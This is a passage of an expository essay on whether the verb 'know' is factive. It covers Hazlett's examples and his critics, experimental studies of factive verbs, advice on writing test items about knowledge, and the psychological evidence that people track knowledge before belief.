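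Other supposedly factive verbs behave in the same way. Hazlett (2012), in *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge*, imagines a doctor in 1975 who tells a patient, "In medical school, I learned that stress causes ulcers", and advises him to avoid faculty meetings for a while. In 1995 another doctor says the same words to a colleague while complaining about the nonsense she was taught. Only the first doctor takes it for granted that stress causes ulcers.

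Hazlett thinks people mostly speak of "knowing" a falsehood when a whole community found it obvious. Historians and sociologists often speak of a society's "knowledge" without implying that it was true. But he also cites a passage from Ian McEwan's novel *The Innocent* about one man, who "knew from experience" that unless he made a great effort, his conversation with a woman would settle into polite questions and answers. He gives in and begins a polite question, but she interrupts to ask what he looks like without his glasses.

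### Why "knows" would still suggest truth

Hazlett argues that people can "know" falsehoods, so he has to explain why we normally infer that it is raining from "Mara knows that it is raining". He treats the inference as a conversational implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for something a speaker conveys that isn't part of what the sentence means. If you ask where to buy petrol and a local says that there is a station around the corner, you will infer that it is open, but the local's sentence is still true if the station has closed for repairs.

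Hazlett's main example is a conversation between two police officers, which Turri quotes at length. One asks whether the FBI has found out how a bomb was made, and the other answers, "They know the bomb was homemade." According to Hazlett, the first officer then reasons as follows.

1. The answer is true only if the FBI has a warranted belief that the bomb was homemade. Warranted beliefs come from reliable methods, so they are usually true, but they can be false.
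2. My colleague is being cooperative, so the answer should be relevant to my question and as informative as I need.
3. I want to find out about the bomb. If my colleague thought that the FBI was wrong, it would be misleading to mention its belief without saying so.
4. My colleague therefore believes that the bomb was homemade, and wants me to believe it too.

Hazlett's account also explains why a denial such as "She doesn't know that the game has started" suggests, though more weakly, that the game has started. He treats this suggestion and the one made by "She knows" as implicatures. His opponents usually need two explanations, because they think that "She knows that the game has started" entails that it has, while the denial only suggests it.

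### What he leaves open

Hazlett's conclusion is about the word "know". In 2010 he allowed that philosophers may study a kind of knowledge that requires truth, but argued that they should then stop using ordinary talk as evidence about it. He called this a divorce between the theory of knowledge and the theory of what people mean by "know".

The 2012 paper focuses on the argument that knowledge requires truth because "know" is factive. Hazlett points out that people can presuppose something without their words entailing it, so the argument fails if "factive" has its older sense, which concerns only presupposition. Someone who asks "Does Melissa know that the game's started?" presupposes that the game has started, but the question does not entail that it has. Hazlett also compares knowledge with ignorance. A person can be ignorant only of a fact, so ignorance seems to require truth as much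 as knowledge does, yet nobody would call truth part of the nature of ignorance.

This counts against deriving the truth axiom from presupposition alone. But the stronger evidence for the axiom comes from plain assertions such as "She knows it, but it is false", which sounds contradictory. Hazlett also suggests that the truth condition could be defended without appealing to language, since knowledge may be a valuable achievement and grasping the truth may be part of what makes it valuable. By the end of the paper, he softens his recommendation from a divorce to "a trial separation".

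One can therefore accept everything Hazlett says about the verb and still hold that the state philosophers study is factive. Turri also doubts that philosophers would have to study knowledge separately from the ordinary concept even if Hazlett were right about the verb. If the ordinary concept differed from the philosophers' concept only by not requiring truth, it would still be a good guide to everything else about knowledge.

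### Protagonist projection

In 1997 the philosopher Richard Holton proposed another explanation of such sentences, which he called protagonist projection. Speakers sometimes describe a situation from the point of view of someone in it, using words they would not otherwise use. In one of Hazlett's examples, someone says that a man gave a woman a diamond ring, but that "the diamonds turned out to be made of glass". The speaker calls the stones diamonds because they seemed to be diamonds to the people in the story, and nobody who hears the sentence concludes that diamonds can be glass.

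The sentence about ulcers fits this pattern well. In 1975 everyone thought they knew what caused ulcers, and the speaker adopts their point of view in the first half of the sentence and drops it in the second. We can replace "knew" with "thought they knew" without losing anything the speaker meant. The passage from *The Innocent* is an even clearer case, because novelists often narrate from a character's point of view.

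Hazlett objects that this explanation assumes too much about ordinary speakers. The remark about the ring works only because both speaker and listener understand that diamonds can't be glass. If the ulcer sentence works the same way, its speaker and listener must understand that nobody can know a falsehood. Hazlett doubts that most people understand this, since students in introductory courses often give muddled answers when they first meet the truth condition.

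But people can follow a rule without being able to state it. Many fluent English speakers could not explain when to use "the" instead of "a", but they notice when someone gets it wrong. Similarly, students who hesitate over the principle that knowledge requires truth may still say that a friend who was wrong about the train times only thought he knew them. To find out whether speakers treat "knew" in the ulcer sentence literally, we have to ask them about that sentence, not about the principle.

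### Turri's replies

Turri offers a simpler reply. He grants that Hazlett's sentences are true, but argues that we can read them so that nobody in them knows a falsehood. The word "everyone" in the ulcer sentence is already an exaggeration, so we may take the sentence to mean that some people knew that stress caused some ulcers, before the doctors proved that bacteria cause some ulcers. Both claims could then be true. In the *Titanic* example, "wrong" could mean that what the captain knows is unsuited to avoiding an iceberg.

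To test this reply, suppose the doctors had proved that stress never causes ulcers. "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers, until two doctors proved that it never does" sounds about as natural as the original, yet nobody could have known that stress caused some ulcers if it caused none. Turri's reading therefore can't fully explain why such sentences sound natural, although he also says we can dismiss "everyone knew" as overstatement. Hazlett finds the reading of "wrong" unpersuasive too, because such remarks would sound just as acceptable with "false".

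Turri argues more successfully against the claim that the inference to truth is an implicature. Speakers can normally cancel an implicature by denying it, as they can with the suggestion that the knave left some of the tarts. But it sounds terrible to say that a colleague knows Iran has built a nuclear bomb, although it hasn't.

Hazlett replies that speakers can't always cancel an implicature on the spot. In an example he takes from the philosopher Matt Weiner, a standing passenger on a crowded train tells a woman sprawled across two seats that she is curious whether it would be physically possible for the woman to make room. Adding "Not that you should; I'm just curious" only makes the hint ruder. Hazlett therefore thinks an implicature only has to be cancellable in the sense that the same words can be used in some other context without suggesting the same thing. "Everybody knew that stress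 causes ulcers" implies in a 1975 lecture that stress does cause ulcers, but a speaker in a 1995 lecture can say the same words and continue, "They're actually caused by bacterial infection."

Hazlett gives separate explanations for why two such sentences sound wrong. "I know it's a local train, but it isn't" is always absurd, because the speaker claims to know, and therefore to believe, that it's a local train, and then denies that it is one. "The FBI know that the bomb was homemade, but it wasn't" sounds wrong because the listener wanted to hear about the bomb, and the FBI's mistaken view of it is irrelevant.

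Turri had already described a case that this second explanation does not fit. In his case, both officers are terrorist moles who built the bomb in a sophisticated facility and tricked the FBI into a reliable but false belief that it was homemade. One asks what the FBI has learned, and the other answers, "They know the bomb was homemade." Each knows that the other knows the truth, so the answer cannot mislead anyone, and the FBI's opinion is exactly what they want to discuss. The answer still seems false. The natural answer is that the FBI thinks the bomb was homemade, and the truth axiom explains why.

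Turri also compares "knows" with "knows it is true". People sometimes say that our ancestors knew that the Earth was flat, but nobody says that they knew it was true that the Earth was flat. If the two phrases mean the same thing, "knows" is factive because "knows it is true" is. If they differ in meaning, philosophers can study what "knows it is true" expresses, so ordinary language is still useful to them. The comparison weakens the ulcer example, since "Everyone knew it was true that stress caused ulcers" sounds much stranger than the original opening. But mentioning truth may make it harder for a speaker to adopt someone else's point of view, even if it doesn't change what "know" means.

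### Does the tense matter?

Most of Hazlett's clearest cases are in the past tense, and Turri notes that the ulcer sentence uses "knew", not "knows". When only the tense and the subject change, both seem to affect the judgments in this table. These judgments are informal, and not all speakers will agree about them.

| | One named person | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Past | "In 1975 Dr Lee knew that stress caused ulcers, but it was false." Strained | "In 1975 everyone knew that stress caused ulcers, but it was false." Acceptable to many people |
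| Present | "Dr Lee knows that stress causes ulcers, but it is false." Sounds contradictory | "Everyone knows that stress causes ulcers, but it is false." Acceptable in an ironic tone |

In reply to the objection about tense, Hazlett argues that if "knows" entails truth and "knew" does not, the entailment cannot come from the nature of knowledge, which was presumably the same in 1975. But this assumes that "knew" is literal in the ulcer sentence. On Holton's view, knowledge required truth in 1975 too, and the past tense only makes it easier to adopt a point of view that people have since abandoned.

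The present tense does not entirely prevent this. Degen and Tonhauser quote an example by the linguist Márta Abrusán in which John, who suffers from paranoia, falsely believes that the police are spying on him, and "he knows they are listening to his phone calls". They also quote Steven Pinker's 1994 book *The Language Instinct*, in which Pinker writes that educated people know that language is man's most important cultural invention, then promises to convince readers that this and their other common opinions are wrong. Both passages use the present tense and an ordinary "that" clause. But both writers also signal that they are describing how things seem to someone else. Abrusán mentions John's paranoia, and Pinker calls what people know "opinions".

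### Tsohatzidis and the two senses of "know"

Savas Tsohatzidis, who replied to Hazlett in the same journal in 2012, accepts that some of these uses are literal. According to Hazlett, he argues that "know" has two senses, one factive and one not, and that philosophers study the factive one. If he is right, uses of the non-factive sense don't threaten the truth axiom.

Tsohatzidis also points out that some of Hazlett's examples work only if another verb in them is factive. In the ulcer sentence, we learn that stress does not cause ulcers from the claim that the doctors "proved" something else does. If people could prove falsehoods, the sentence would leave the cause of ulcers open. Hazlett replies that speakers, not words, presuppose things. A speaker can therefore take the complement of "proved" for granted without doing the same for "knew", even in one sentence.

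Tsohatzidis also objects to how Hazlett treats the evidence. "S knew that p, but not p" is sometimes acceptable, and Hazlett takes this as a sign that it is not contradictory. Tsohatzidis says that Hazlett should then take the many unacceptable cases as a sign that it is contradictory. Hazlett answers that a remark can be unacceptable for many reasons, such as being rude or irrelevant, so the two kinds of evidence are not equally strong. That is fair in general, but he still needs a convincing explanation of why the remark is unacceptable in each case, and the mole example shows how hard it is to find one.

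A common test for whether a word has two senses is to use it once with both meanings. "She arrived in a taxi and a hurry" sounds like a joke because "in" has to change its meaning halfway. "In 1975 doctors knew that smoking caused cancer and that stress caused ulcers" does not sound like a joke, although the first claim is true and the second false. This gives some reason to doubt that "know" has two quite separate senses, but it is not decisive, because closely related senses can often be combined this way without sounding odd. If Tsohatzidis is right, a test question about "know" needs enough context to show which sense it uses.

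### Buckwalter's experiments

The psychologist and the philosopher would both like to know what ordinary speakers mean by these sentences, and one way to find out is to ask them for a paraphrase. Buckwalter (2014), in *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection*, reports five experiments of this kind. In the first, people read Hazlett's ulcer sentence with the words about knowing in bold, and chose which of two descriptions best captured what those words meant:

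- Everyone thought they knew
- Everyone really did know

Buckwalter also adapted the example from *Titanic* and added sentences with "learned" and "realized". In the "learned" sentence, the speaker says they learned at school that the First World War was fought to make the world safe for democracy, when it was really fought for the Western imperial powers.

Hazlett, who discussed these results before they were published, reports that the great majority of people chose "thought they knew" for the ulcer sentence. For the school sentence, about half chose "thought they learned" and half chose "really did learn".

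The second experiment used the present tense. A biologist called Dr Scully consults her notes and tells a colleague, "I know that this is a specimen of *Calcinus hazletti*." The crab actually belongs to a different species, and people chose between "Dr. Scully thought she knew" and "Dr. Scully really did know". Other versions replaced "know" with "learned", "realized" or "believe". The "believe" version is a useful comparison because Dr Scully really does believe her false claim, so someone who understands the question should not choose "thought she believed" merely because the crab is of another species. The design also avoids the absurdity of "I know it, but it isn't so", since the narrator, not Dr Scully, says that she is wrong.

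Buckwalter concludes from the five experiments that people do not use "know" literally in these cases and that protagonist projection explains the cases better. Hazlett has two objections to the inference from the ulcer sentence. The first is that asking people to choose between two descriptions can hide the possibility that both are true. If someone asks whether there really was a petrol station around the corner or the local misled you, you will say the local misled you, even though there was a station. People may similarly choose "thought they knew" just to show they understood that stress does not cause ulcers.

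The other is that "really" is ambiguous. Someone who asks whether the ancients really knew that the Earth was flat may want to find out whether the Earth is flat, or whether the ancients were sure of it or only treated it as a hypothesis. Hazlett thinks this ambiguity may explain the even split over "learned".

These are reasonable worries about a forced choice, but they do not explain why the two verbs gave such different results. If people chose "thought" only to acknowledge that the claim was false, they should have done so about equally often for both verbs. Hazlett admits that the difference needs an explanation. A simple explanation is that "we learned it at school" can mean that teachers taught it, whereas "know" has no similar everyday meaning that would make "really did know" an easy choice. The results therefore support protagonist projection, although asking people to paraphrase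 a sentence cannot by itself settle what the sentence literally means.

### Degen and Tonhauser's six experiments

Paraphrases show how people interpret a few unusual sentences. Degen and Tonhauser asked a broader question, whether people's judgments separate factive verbs from all the others. They took 20 expressions and sorted them as linguists usually do:

- Factive: "know", "discover", "reveal", "see" and "be annoyed"
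- Factive in some uses: "acknowledge", "admit", "announce", "confess", "confirm", "establish", "hear", "inform" and "prove"
- Not factive: "pretend", "suggest", "say", "think", "be right" and "demonstrate"

They combined each expression with the same 20 "that" clauses, making 400 sentences, so that no verb would score high merely because its sentences were more believable. Different groups of people then judged whether the clause projected (was still implied when the sentence was a question), whether it followed from a plain statement, and whether making that statement while denying the clause was contradictory.

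| What people judged | Answers | People analysed | Where "know" fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is someone who asks a question with the verb certain of the complement? | Slider | 266 | Second, after "be annoyed" |
| The same | Yes or no | 436 | First |
| Does the complement follow from a true statement? | Slider | 259 | Sixth, and below clear entailments |
| The same | Yes or no | 375 | Third, and not reliably below clear entailments |
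| Is it contradictory to add "but he didn't"? | Slider | 263 | Third, and below clear contradictions |
| The same | Yes or no | 353 | Fifth, and below clear contradictions |

"Know" did well throughout, but projection did not separate the factive verbs from the others, and requiring entailment as well does not help. When people answered on a slider, only "prove" and "be right" were statistically indistinguishable from clear entailments, but their complements were among those that projected least. Yes-or-no answers added "know", "see", "discover" and "confirm" to these two. No verb qualified as factive on the tests of contradiction.

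Any cut-off would be arbitrary, since averages of 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85 would each produce a different list of factive verbs. Random noise probably doesn't explain the missing boundary, because the order of the verbs was almost the same whether people answered questions about projection with a slider or with yes or no (the rank correlation was 0.983). A statistical model that treated each verb individually also predicted these answers better than one that sorted the verbs into two classes, even allowing for the first model's greater complexity.

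The MegaVeridicality dataset, one of the larger collections of judgments they re-examined, bears on Hazlett's examples. It covers 517 verbs in deliberately vague sentences, such as "Somebody knew that a particular thing happened", each followed by a question about whether that thing happened. All the answers for "know" were "yes", as they were for 96 other verbs. Each verb received only 9 to 20 such ratings, but the result suggests that the past tense does not by itself weaken the inference. The ulcer sentence is in the past tense too, but it also indicates that opinion has changed.

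These experiments do not support Hazlett's claim that people can literally know falsehoods, since even "be right" failed the strictest test. They do count against using a simple list of factive verbs to predict how people will answer.

### Can a sharp category produce graded ratings?

An average can be graded even when every judgment is all or nothing. Grove and White, in *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge*, illustrate this with the sentence "My uncle is running the race". Suppose people rate from 1 to 10 how likely the uncle is to be a good manager. Those who think he is competing may answer 2, and those who think he is organising the event may answer 8. If the group splits evenly, the average is 5, even though "running" has no meaning halfway between competing and organising.

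The same could be true of factive verbs. Suppose that a share π of people take a question to presuppose its complement and give a rating of 1, while the rest go by how likely the complement seems and give a rating of r. The average is then

π × 1 + (1 − π) × r

If π is 0.7 and r is 0.4, the average is 0.82, even though nobody gave that rating. The verbs could therefore form a smooth scale just because people interpret some of them factively more often than others.

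Degen and Tonhauser had considered this reply. They accepted that statistical methods can find several groups of answers within one set of ratings, but thought it premature to use them without a theory of what the groups were. Grove and White built models to supply such a theory. In one kind of model, on each occasion a person either takes the complement as presupposed or does not. In the other, the verb itself makes the complement more certain to some degree.

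Grove and White fitted both the all-or-nothing and the gradual models to data from experiments that Degen and Tonhauser had published in 2021. *Experimental paradigms*, a page on Grove's website, explains that those experiments varied how likely the complement was. For instance, people judged whether a speaker called Noah was certain that Sophia had got a tattoo. Degen and Tonhauser reasoned that if "know" always triggers a presupposition, Noah should seem certain however unlikely the tattoo is. If projection is a matter of degree, he should seem more certain when the tattoo is more likely. Grove and White's all-or-nothing models allow a third possibility, in which likelihood affects only the people who do not take the tattoo as presupposed. These models fitted the data better than the gradual ones. They also did better on three further datasets that Grove and White collected, one of them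 from a repeat of the original experiment.

A listener who hears "Did doctors in 1975 know that stress caused ulcers?" may think the speaker accepts that stress causes ulcers and is asking whether doctors had found out yet. Or the listener may take it as a question about medical opinion in 1975. According to Grove and White, a listener settles on one of these interpretations each time. *Exploring additional dimensions*, also on Grove's website, reports that their models give "know" and "discover" a high probability of a factive interpretation, "think" and "say" a low one, and "confirm" and "prove" something in between.

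This is a good answer to the argument that graded averages rule out a sharp distinction. It does not restore the traditional list, because "know" can still sometimes have a non-factive interpretation. Grove and White cite Kane, Gantt and White (2022), which found a coherent class of factive verbs. But the clearest members of that class were emotional verbs such as "love" and "hate", while "know" and "realize" fell into classes with weaker inferences.

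Grove and White's models also leave open whether people can know falsehoods. A question has a non-factive interpretation when the speaker does not take the complement for granted, and someone who thinks that knowledge requires truth can ask such a question too. For example, a person who has no idea what the weather is like can sensibly ask, "Does Mara know that it is raining?"

Roberts and Simons (2023) separate these issues differently. They argue that factive verbs have no presupposition built into their meaning, and that the verbs' meanings and general principles of conversation together predict which inferences survive in questions and denials. So Hazlett, or anyone else, can prefer a pragmatic account of presupposition without denying that "knows" entails truth.

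### What a test writer may assume

Suppose a test item consists only of the sentence "Mara knows that the museum is closed" and the question "Is the museum closed?" The test's writer can count "yes" as correct without deciding between Hazlett and his critics. The critics think the sentence entails that the museum is closed. Hazlett thinks it merely implies this, but he agrees that speakers normally use "knows" in this way. Nothing here suggests an exception, because the sentence is about one person and does not mention a discarded theory, a mistaken character or a later discovery.

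The assumption is less safe if the test adds such details. A question about entailment works poorly if it uses "everyone knew", tells a story from a character's point of view, or includes a claim that most people recognise as false. Given "Mara knows that the Earth is flat", a careful reader may reject the sentence or take "knows" to mean "is convinced". Someone who then answers that the Earth is not flat has not necessarily misunderstood the verb. This matters for KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions for language models that relies on a factive reading of "know".

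Test writers should also distinguish what they state themselves from what a character says. If they write that Dr Scully knows which species the crab is, her identification is correct. If they have Dr Scully say "I know", we learn only that she claims to know, and Buckwalter's biologist made that claim about the wrong species.

Approximate figures raise a different problem. According to *Knowing Falsely* (2022), Buckwalter and Turri, who both defended the truth requirement against Hazlett's examples, have since argued that people can know approximations that are strictly false. On this view, someone may know that a lake is ten kilometres wide when it is 9.8. Shaffer's *Can Knowledge Really Be Non-Factive?* (2021) critically examines whether knowledge could require only approximate truth. A test writer can avoid the dispute by using claims that are plainly true or false, such as "the museum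 is closed".

Questions and denials need a more lenient answer key. "Does Mara know that the museum is closed?" normally suggests that the museum is closed, but someone who answers that the question leaves this unsettled has not made a logical mistake.

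## The hypothesis that people track knowledge before belief

Psychologists have studied how children and animals come to treat others as knowing things. They call the ability to work out what others know, think or want "mindreading", and for about forty years their main test of it has been whether someone can recognise another person's false belief. Several psychologists and philosophers now argue that recognising knowledge is simpler, and that people learn to do it earlier.

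The hypothesis matters to Williamson's thesis that knowing is a state of mind, as he noted in *Knowledge and Its Limits*. Antilici explains in *Knowledge First* that if the concept of belief were part of the concept of knowledge, children should acquire the concept of belief first, but they seem to acquire the concept of knowledge first.

### Why philosophers and psychologists disagree

When philosophers list mental states, they usually name beliefs, desires, intentions and sensations such as pain. Psychologists give almost the same list but add knowledge. In *Knowledge as a mental state*, Nagel (2011) looks for the source of this difference and argues that the philosophers are mistaken.

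Most philosophers reason that something with a non-mental part is not mental as a whole. Nagel's example is homicide, which requires both an intention to kill and a death, so nobody calls it a mental event. On the standard view, knowing is likewise only partly mental.

Nagel concludes that psychologists and philosophers disagree because they have different views about whether knowledge or belief is the more basic concept, not because they use the word "knowledge" differently. Most philosophers start with belief and build knowledge from it, whereas most psychologists who study mindreading regard belief as the more sophisticated concept. Both groups agree about the standard examples of knowledge, such as seeing something in good conditions, remembering it or hearing it from a reliable person. Some psychologists do write about the "accuracy of knowledge", as if people could know things that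 are false, but Nagel takes this as a loose way of referring to what people think they know.

A child might recognise that someone knows something without having the concept of belief, even if everyone who knows something also believes it. Nagel's analogy is a monkey that can recognise its own species without having any concept of mammals, even though every member of that species is a mammal.

### Why knowledge might be easier to attribute

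Nagel uses the psychologist Ian Apperly's version of the standard false-belief story. Sally sees an object in a round box and leaves the room. While she is away, Andrew moves it to a square box. When asked where Sally will expect to find it, most adults say the round box. But the story is also consistent with Sally guessing that Andrew has moved it, knowing this because of something he told her earlier, or even believing that it has teleported.

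We choose the round box because Sally would have known the object was there if nothing unusual had happened. We therefore rely on our sense of how people normally come to know things to work out what she falsely believes.

Attributing a false belief also takes more work than attributing knowledge. If Sally knows where the object is, we need only our own picture of the room and a judgment about which parts of it she is aware of. If she is wrong, we need a second picture that conflicts with ours, and we have to keep the two separate. Nagel thinks even a belief that is true by luck takes extra effort to attribute, because we have to consider how Sally could have been wrong.

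Nagel also argues that if we understand people well by attributing knowledge to them, we have good reason to think that knowing is a mental state. This step is less secure, because her own reply to Williamson's critics shows that a natural and useful way of thinking can be wrong about what it describes. In that reply, she suggests that our feeling that mental states lie wholly inside a person is an illusion, similar to people's natural feeling that a moving object has an inner "impetus" that keeps it going.

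### Four marks of knowledge

In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues use evidence from animals, children and adults to argue that the capacity to attribute knowledge evolved before the capacity to attribute belief, appears earlier in childhood and works faster in adults. They also argue that people can attribute knowledge without first attributing belief. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2021 with more than thirty commentaries.

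An ape cannot tell an experimenter that it takes a rival to know something, rather than merely to have seen it. Phillips and colleagues therefore look for four features that together distinguish attributions of knowledge from other attributions:

1. They are factive. If you think the moon landing was real, you can say that Bob believes it was faked, but not that he knows it was.
2. They require more than true belief. Someone who is right only by luck, as in a Gettier case, does not count as knowing.
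3. They can concern things the observer does not know. You can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper when you have no idea yourself. Phillips and colleagues call this representing "egocentric ignorance".
4. They are not tied to one sense. People can know the same thing by seeing it, hearing about it or working it out.

Factivity here means that observers credit others with knowing only what the observers themselves take to be true. An observer who wrongly thinks that it is raining may credit Mara with knowing this, although the truth axiom implies that she does not know it. The experiments can therefore show whether animals and children treat knowledge as factive, but not whether it is factive.

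The third feature may explain why such an ability would evolve. Suppose a ball is in one of two boxes and you don't know which. Realising that someone else knows will not help you predict where they will look, but you will know whom to ask. Phillips and colleagues suggest that people and other primates attribute knowledge mainly to learn from others. They point out that English speakers say someone "knows where the ball is" but never "believes where the ball is".

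### Apes and monkeys

Early experiments suggested that chimpanzees did not understand knowledge. They begged for food as readily from trainers wearing blindfolds as from trainers who could see them. The results changed when psychologists made the animals compete. In an experiment from 2001 that Nagel describes, a low-ranking chimpanzee watched someone hide food while a dominant chimpanzee either watched or did not. The experimenters then released both animals, giving the low-ranking one a short head start. It was more likely to go for the food when its rival had not seen it hidden. When the experimenters replaced a dominant animal that had watched with one that had not, the low-ranking chimpanzee no longer avoided the food, so it was keeping track of who had seen what.

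A later experiment added a condition in which the rival had a false belief. The rival either saw where the food ended up, missed the food being taken out and put back in the same container, or missed it being moved to a different one. Chimpanzees went for the better food more often in both cases where the rival had missed something. They treated these two cases alike, even though the rival had a false belief only when the food had been moved to a different container.

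The most informative experiment tested whether apes could recognize that someone else knew something they themselves did not. Chimpanzees and bonobos saw a human competitor watch an experimenter put food in one of two containers, but they could not see which one. The experimenter then swapped the containers in front of everyone. The apes preferred the container that the competitor reached for, as expected if they thought the competitor knew where the food was. In another version, the experimenter swapped the containers while the competitor was not looking. The apes should then have chosen the container the competitor did not reach for, because the competitor would reach for the wrong one. Five-year-old children could work this out, but the apes failed to.

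Monkeys tend to look longer at what they did not expect, and experiments that measure how long they look at a scene show a similar pattern. When a person had seen an object go into a box, rhesus monkeys looked longer if she reached for the wrong box. When the object moved while she was looking away, they looked equally long whichever box she reached for, so they seemed to have no expectation about where she would reach.

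Another study tested whether monkeys distinguish knowledge from true belief. The monkeys saw a person watch a piece of fruit go into a container, and then a screen blocked her view. If the fruit moved out and back in, the monkeys stopped expecting her to reach for it. If only the container moved away and back, they still expected her to reach for the fruit. This difference is hard to explain if the monkeys were only tracking true beliefs, because her belief about the fruit's location was still true in both cases.

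A sceptic can say that the animals rely on rules about behaviour, such as "a dominant chimpanzee will go for food it has recently been looking at". Nagel answers that apes could pass the false-belief tests with an equally simple rule, such as "a rival that was absent when the food moved will go to the old location". It is hard to see why apes would learn the first rule and not the second, unless the difference between knowledge and belief matters to them.

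The evidence that apes recognise knowledge gained through different senses is less consistent. Phillips and colleagues cite a study in which chimpanzees made the same inferences from what others could hear as from what they could see, but Nagel cites one in which chimpanzees ignored what a competitor could hear. The case for factivity also rests largely on the animals' failures. An animal that can attribute only knowledge should fail false-belief tests, but an animal might also fail them because they are too demanding in other ways.

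### The order in which children succeed

Children begin to use "know" before "think" and use it more often. Nagel reports a study of over 200,000 spontaneous remarks by English-speaking children up to the age of six. "Know" was the main verb in 70% of their claims about what people know or think, and "think" in 26%. Children learning Mandarin and Cantonese also use a word for knowing first. Before the age of about four, children tend to treat "think" as if it were factive. When someone believes something false and children are asked whether that person thinks it, they often say no, as if they had been asked whether the person knows it.

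Word counts alone do not show which concept comes first, because children often hear both verbs in phrases like "know what?" that have little to do with anyone's mental state. Hogrefe, Wimmer and Perner compared the concepts more directly in 1986. They showed two children a domino box containing dominoes and sent one child out of the room. While the other child watched, they replaced the dominoes with something unexpected. They then asked the child who had stayed whether the absent child knew what was in the box now, and what the absent child would say was in it.

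| Age | Correctly said that the absent child did not know | Correctly predicted what the absent child would say |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 6% |
| 4 | 81% | 44% |
| 5 | 88% | 76% |

If children judged whether someone knows something by first working out what the person believes, the two columns should be much closer. However, a child who guesses will answer the knowledge question correctly half the time, so the result for three-year-olds is hard to interpret. The result for four-year-olds is stronger, because 81% is well above chance. Children also still find the prediction difficult when they only have to choose between two pictures, so having to answer in words does not fully explain the gap.

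The same order appears in other studies. Phillips and colleagues report that children often attribute knowledge correctly at three but usually don't attribute false beliefs correctly until four or later. Most children pass the tests in this order in Western and non-Western cultures, and the order also holds among deaf children and children with autism.

Young children also have trouble predicting what someone will do based on a true belief that falls short of knowledge. In one story, Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the red cupboard. While he is away, his sister takes it out, eats some, thinks about putting it in the green cupboard, then puts it back in the red one. Maxi's belief is still true, but only because she changed her mind. Children aged four to six often fail to predict that he will look in the red cupboard, although they easily predict where he will look in a similar story where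 he has knowledge. Philosophers may disagree about whether Maxi still knows where his chocolate is, but the children do not seem to base their predictions on whether his belief is true.

Much younger children also respond to what others know. If a person repeatedly reaches for one of two toys, six-month-old babies expect her to reach for it again, unless she could not see the other toy. Whether babies can also recognise false beliefs is much less clear. Several studies reported that they can by 15 months or earlier, but researchers have failed to replicate some of the main results.

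### Adults' response times

If adults had to work out what someone believes before deciding what the person knows, they should answer questions about belief at least as quickly as questions about knowledge. Phillips and co-authors tested this in 2018. Participants read about people who believed a fact, had no belief about it, or believed something incompatible with it. They were then asked either whether the person "knows" the fact or whether the person "thinks" it, and answered as quickly and accurately as they could.

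Participants answered faster about "knows" than about "thinks", both when they attributed knowledge and when they denied it. The same was true in French, where the word for "thinks" is more common than the word for "knows", so word frequency alone does not seem to explain the difference.

This counts against the view that attributing belief is a necessary first step, but does not rule it out. Asking whether someone "thinks" the museum is closed can suggest that they don't know it is, so participants may hesitate to say yes when the person does know. That would make their answers about "thinks" slower even if belief were no harder to work out than knowledge. But this hesitation would not so easily explain why participants were also slower to deny that someone thinks something.

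People sometimes attribute knowledge without attributing belief. In a 2013 study, participants read about Kate, who has studied hard for an exam but has little confidence in her memory. She decides to "just guess" that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, which is correct. The great majority said Kate knew the date, but only a small minority said she believed it. Williamson found the similar case of his nervous examinee unclear, but these participants did not treat belief as a precondition for knowledge.

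Turri also found that people's judgments about what someone knows are a better predictor of how they expect that person to act than their judgments about what the person believes. This supports Williamson's claim that we explain actions by citing knowledge, but it does not answer the objections to his burglar example.

### Do apes anticipate false beliefs?

The experiments that most directly challenge the animal evidence track where apes look before a person acts. *Evolutionary foundations of knowledge and belief attribution in nonhuman primates* (2021) points out that great apes and macaques look towards the place where a person falsely believes an object to be, as if they expect the person to go there. Kano and Call conclude in the paper that the capacities to attribute knowledge and belief are both evolutionarily old.

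Critics reply that simpler processes, such as shifts of attention, might guide the animals' eyes. Psychologists call this explanation submentalizing, and Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) designed a control experiment to test it. Kano, Call and Krupenye still defend the original interpretation in *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests*. Phillips and colleagues remain unconvinced, partly because similar tests have not given reliable results even in humans.

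They also reply that even if some apes can recognise false beliefs, no species has been shown to recognise beliefs without recognising knowledge. This is weaker than their original claim, since it fits Kano and Call's view that both capacities are old as well as the view that knowledge came first. If Kano and Call are right, the apes' failures in competitive tests may show only that they cannot use what they understand about a rival's belief when choosing food. This would not affect the evidence from children and adults.

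### Knowledge of things and knowledge of facts

The truth axiom concerns knowing that something is so. An ape that avoids food its rival has seen may understand only that the rival is acquainted with the food, as one can be acquainted with a person or a smell. Tomasello and Starmans raised this objection in their commentaries. In their view, the simple skill is recognising which things others are acquainted with, and recognising which facts others know may be no easier than recognising what they believe.

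Phillips and colleagues reply that attributing knowledge still seems easier than attributing belief when the knowledge clearly concerns facts. Young children can say that Sally does not know that her marble is in the basket before they can say that she believes it is in the box. In French, the response-time experiment used "savoir", the verb for knowing facts, rather than the verb for knowing people. These are good answers about humans, but they do not show that apes attribute knowledge of facts, and Phillips and colleagues doubt that apes can represent abstract propositions.

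Dudley and Kovács question whether attributing knowledge involves attributing a mental state, since an ape might only be keeping track of which objects a rival has had in view. Phillips and colleagues answer that an ape cannot label fruit as "seen by my rival" if it does not know whether there is any fruit in the box. Yet apes treated a rival as a guide to food even when the apes themselves did not know where it was.

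Others accept that people track knowledge before belief but want a better explanation for it. Westra, in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, objects that the original article never identifies what gives knowledge its advantage. Phillips and colleagues reply, much as Nagel does, that attributing knowledge requires only one picture of the world. This also explains why knowledge is factive from the observer's point of view, since an observer cannot treat someone as aware of a part of the world that the observer thinks does not exist.

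*The distinctive character of knowledge* (Nagel, 2020) gives a different account of what makes knowledge special. Nagel treats its factivity as necessary, so that what a person knows must be true. Phillips and colleagues object that monkeys surely have no idea of what must be true. But as Nagel had earlier observed, the ancient Romans could refer to gold without knowing its atomic number. Similarly, a monkey could respond to a state that people can have only towards truths without understanding that this is so.

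Sobel (2021), in *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, finds the main arguments sound but thinks they leave out many cases in which belief seems to develop before knowledge. The claim that knowledge comes first may therefore need exceptions, even if it holds for the tasks psychologists have studied most.

### Does factivity belong to verbs or to states?

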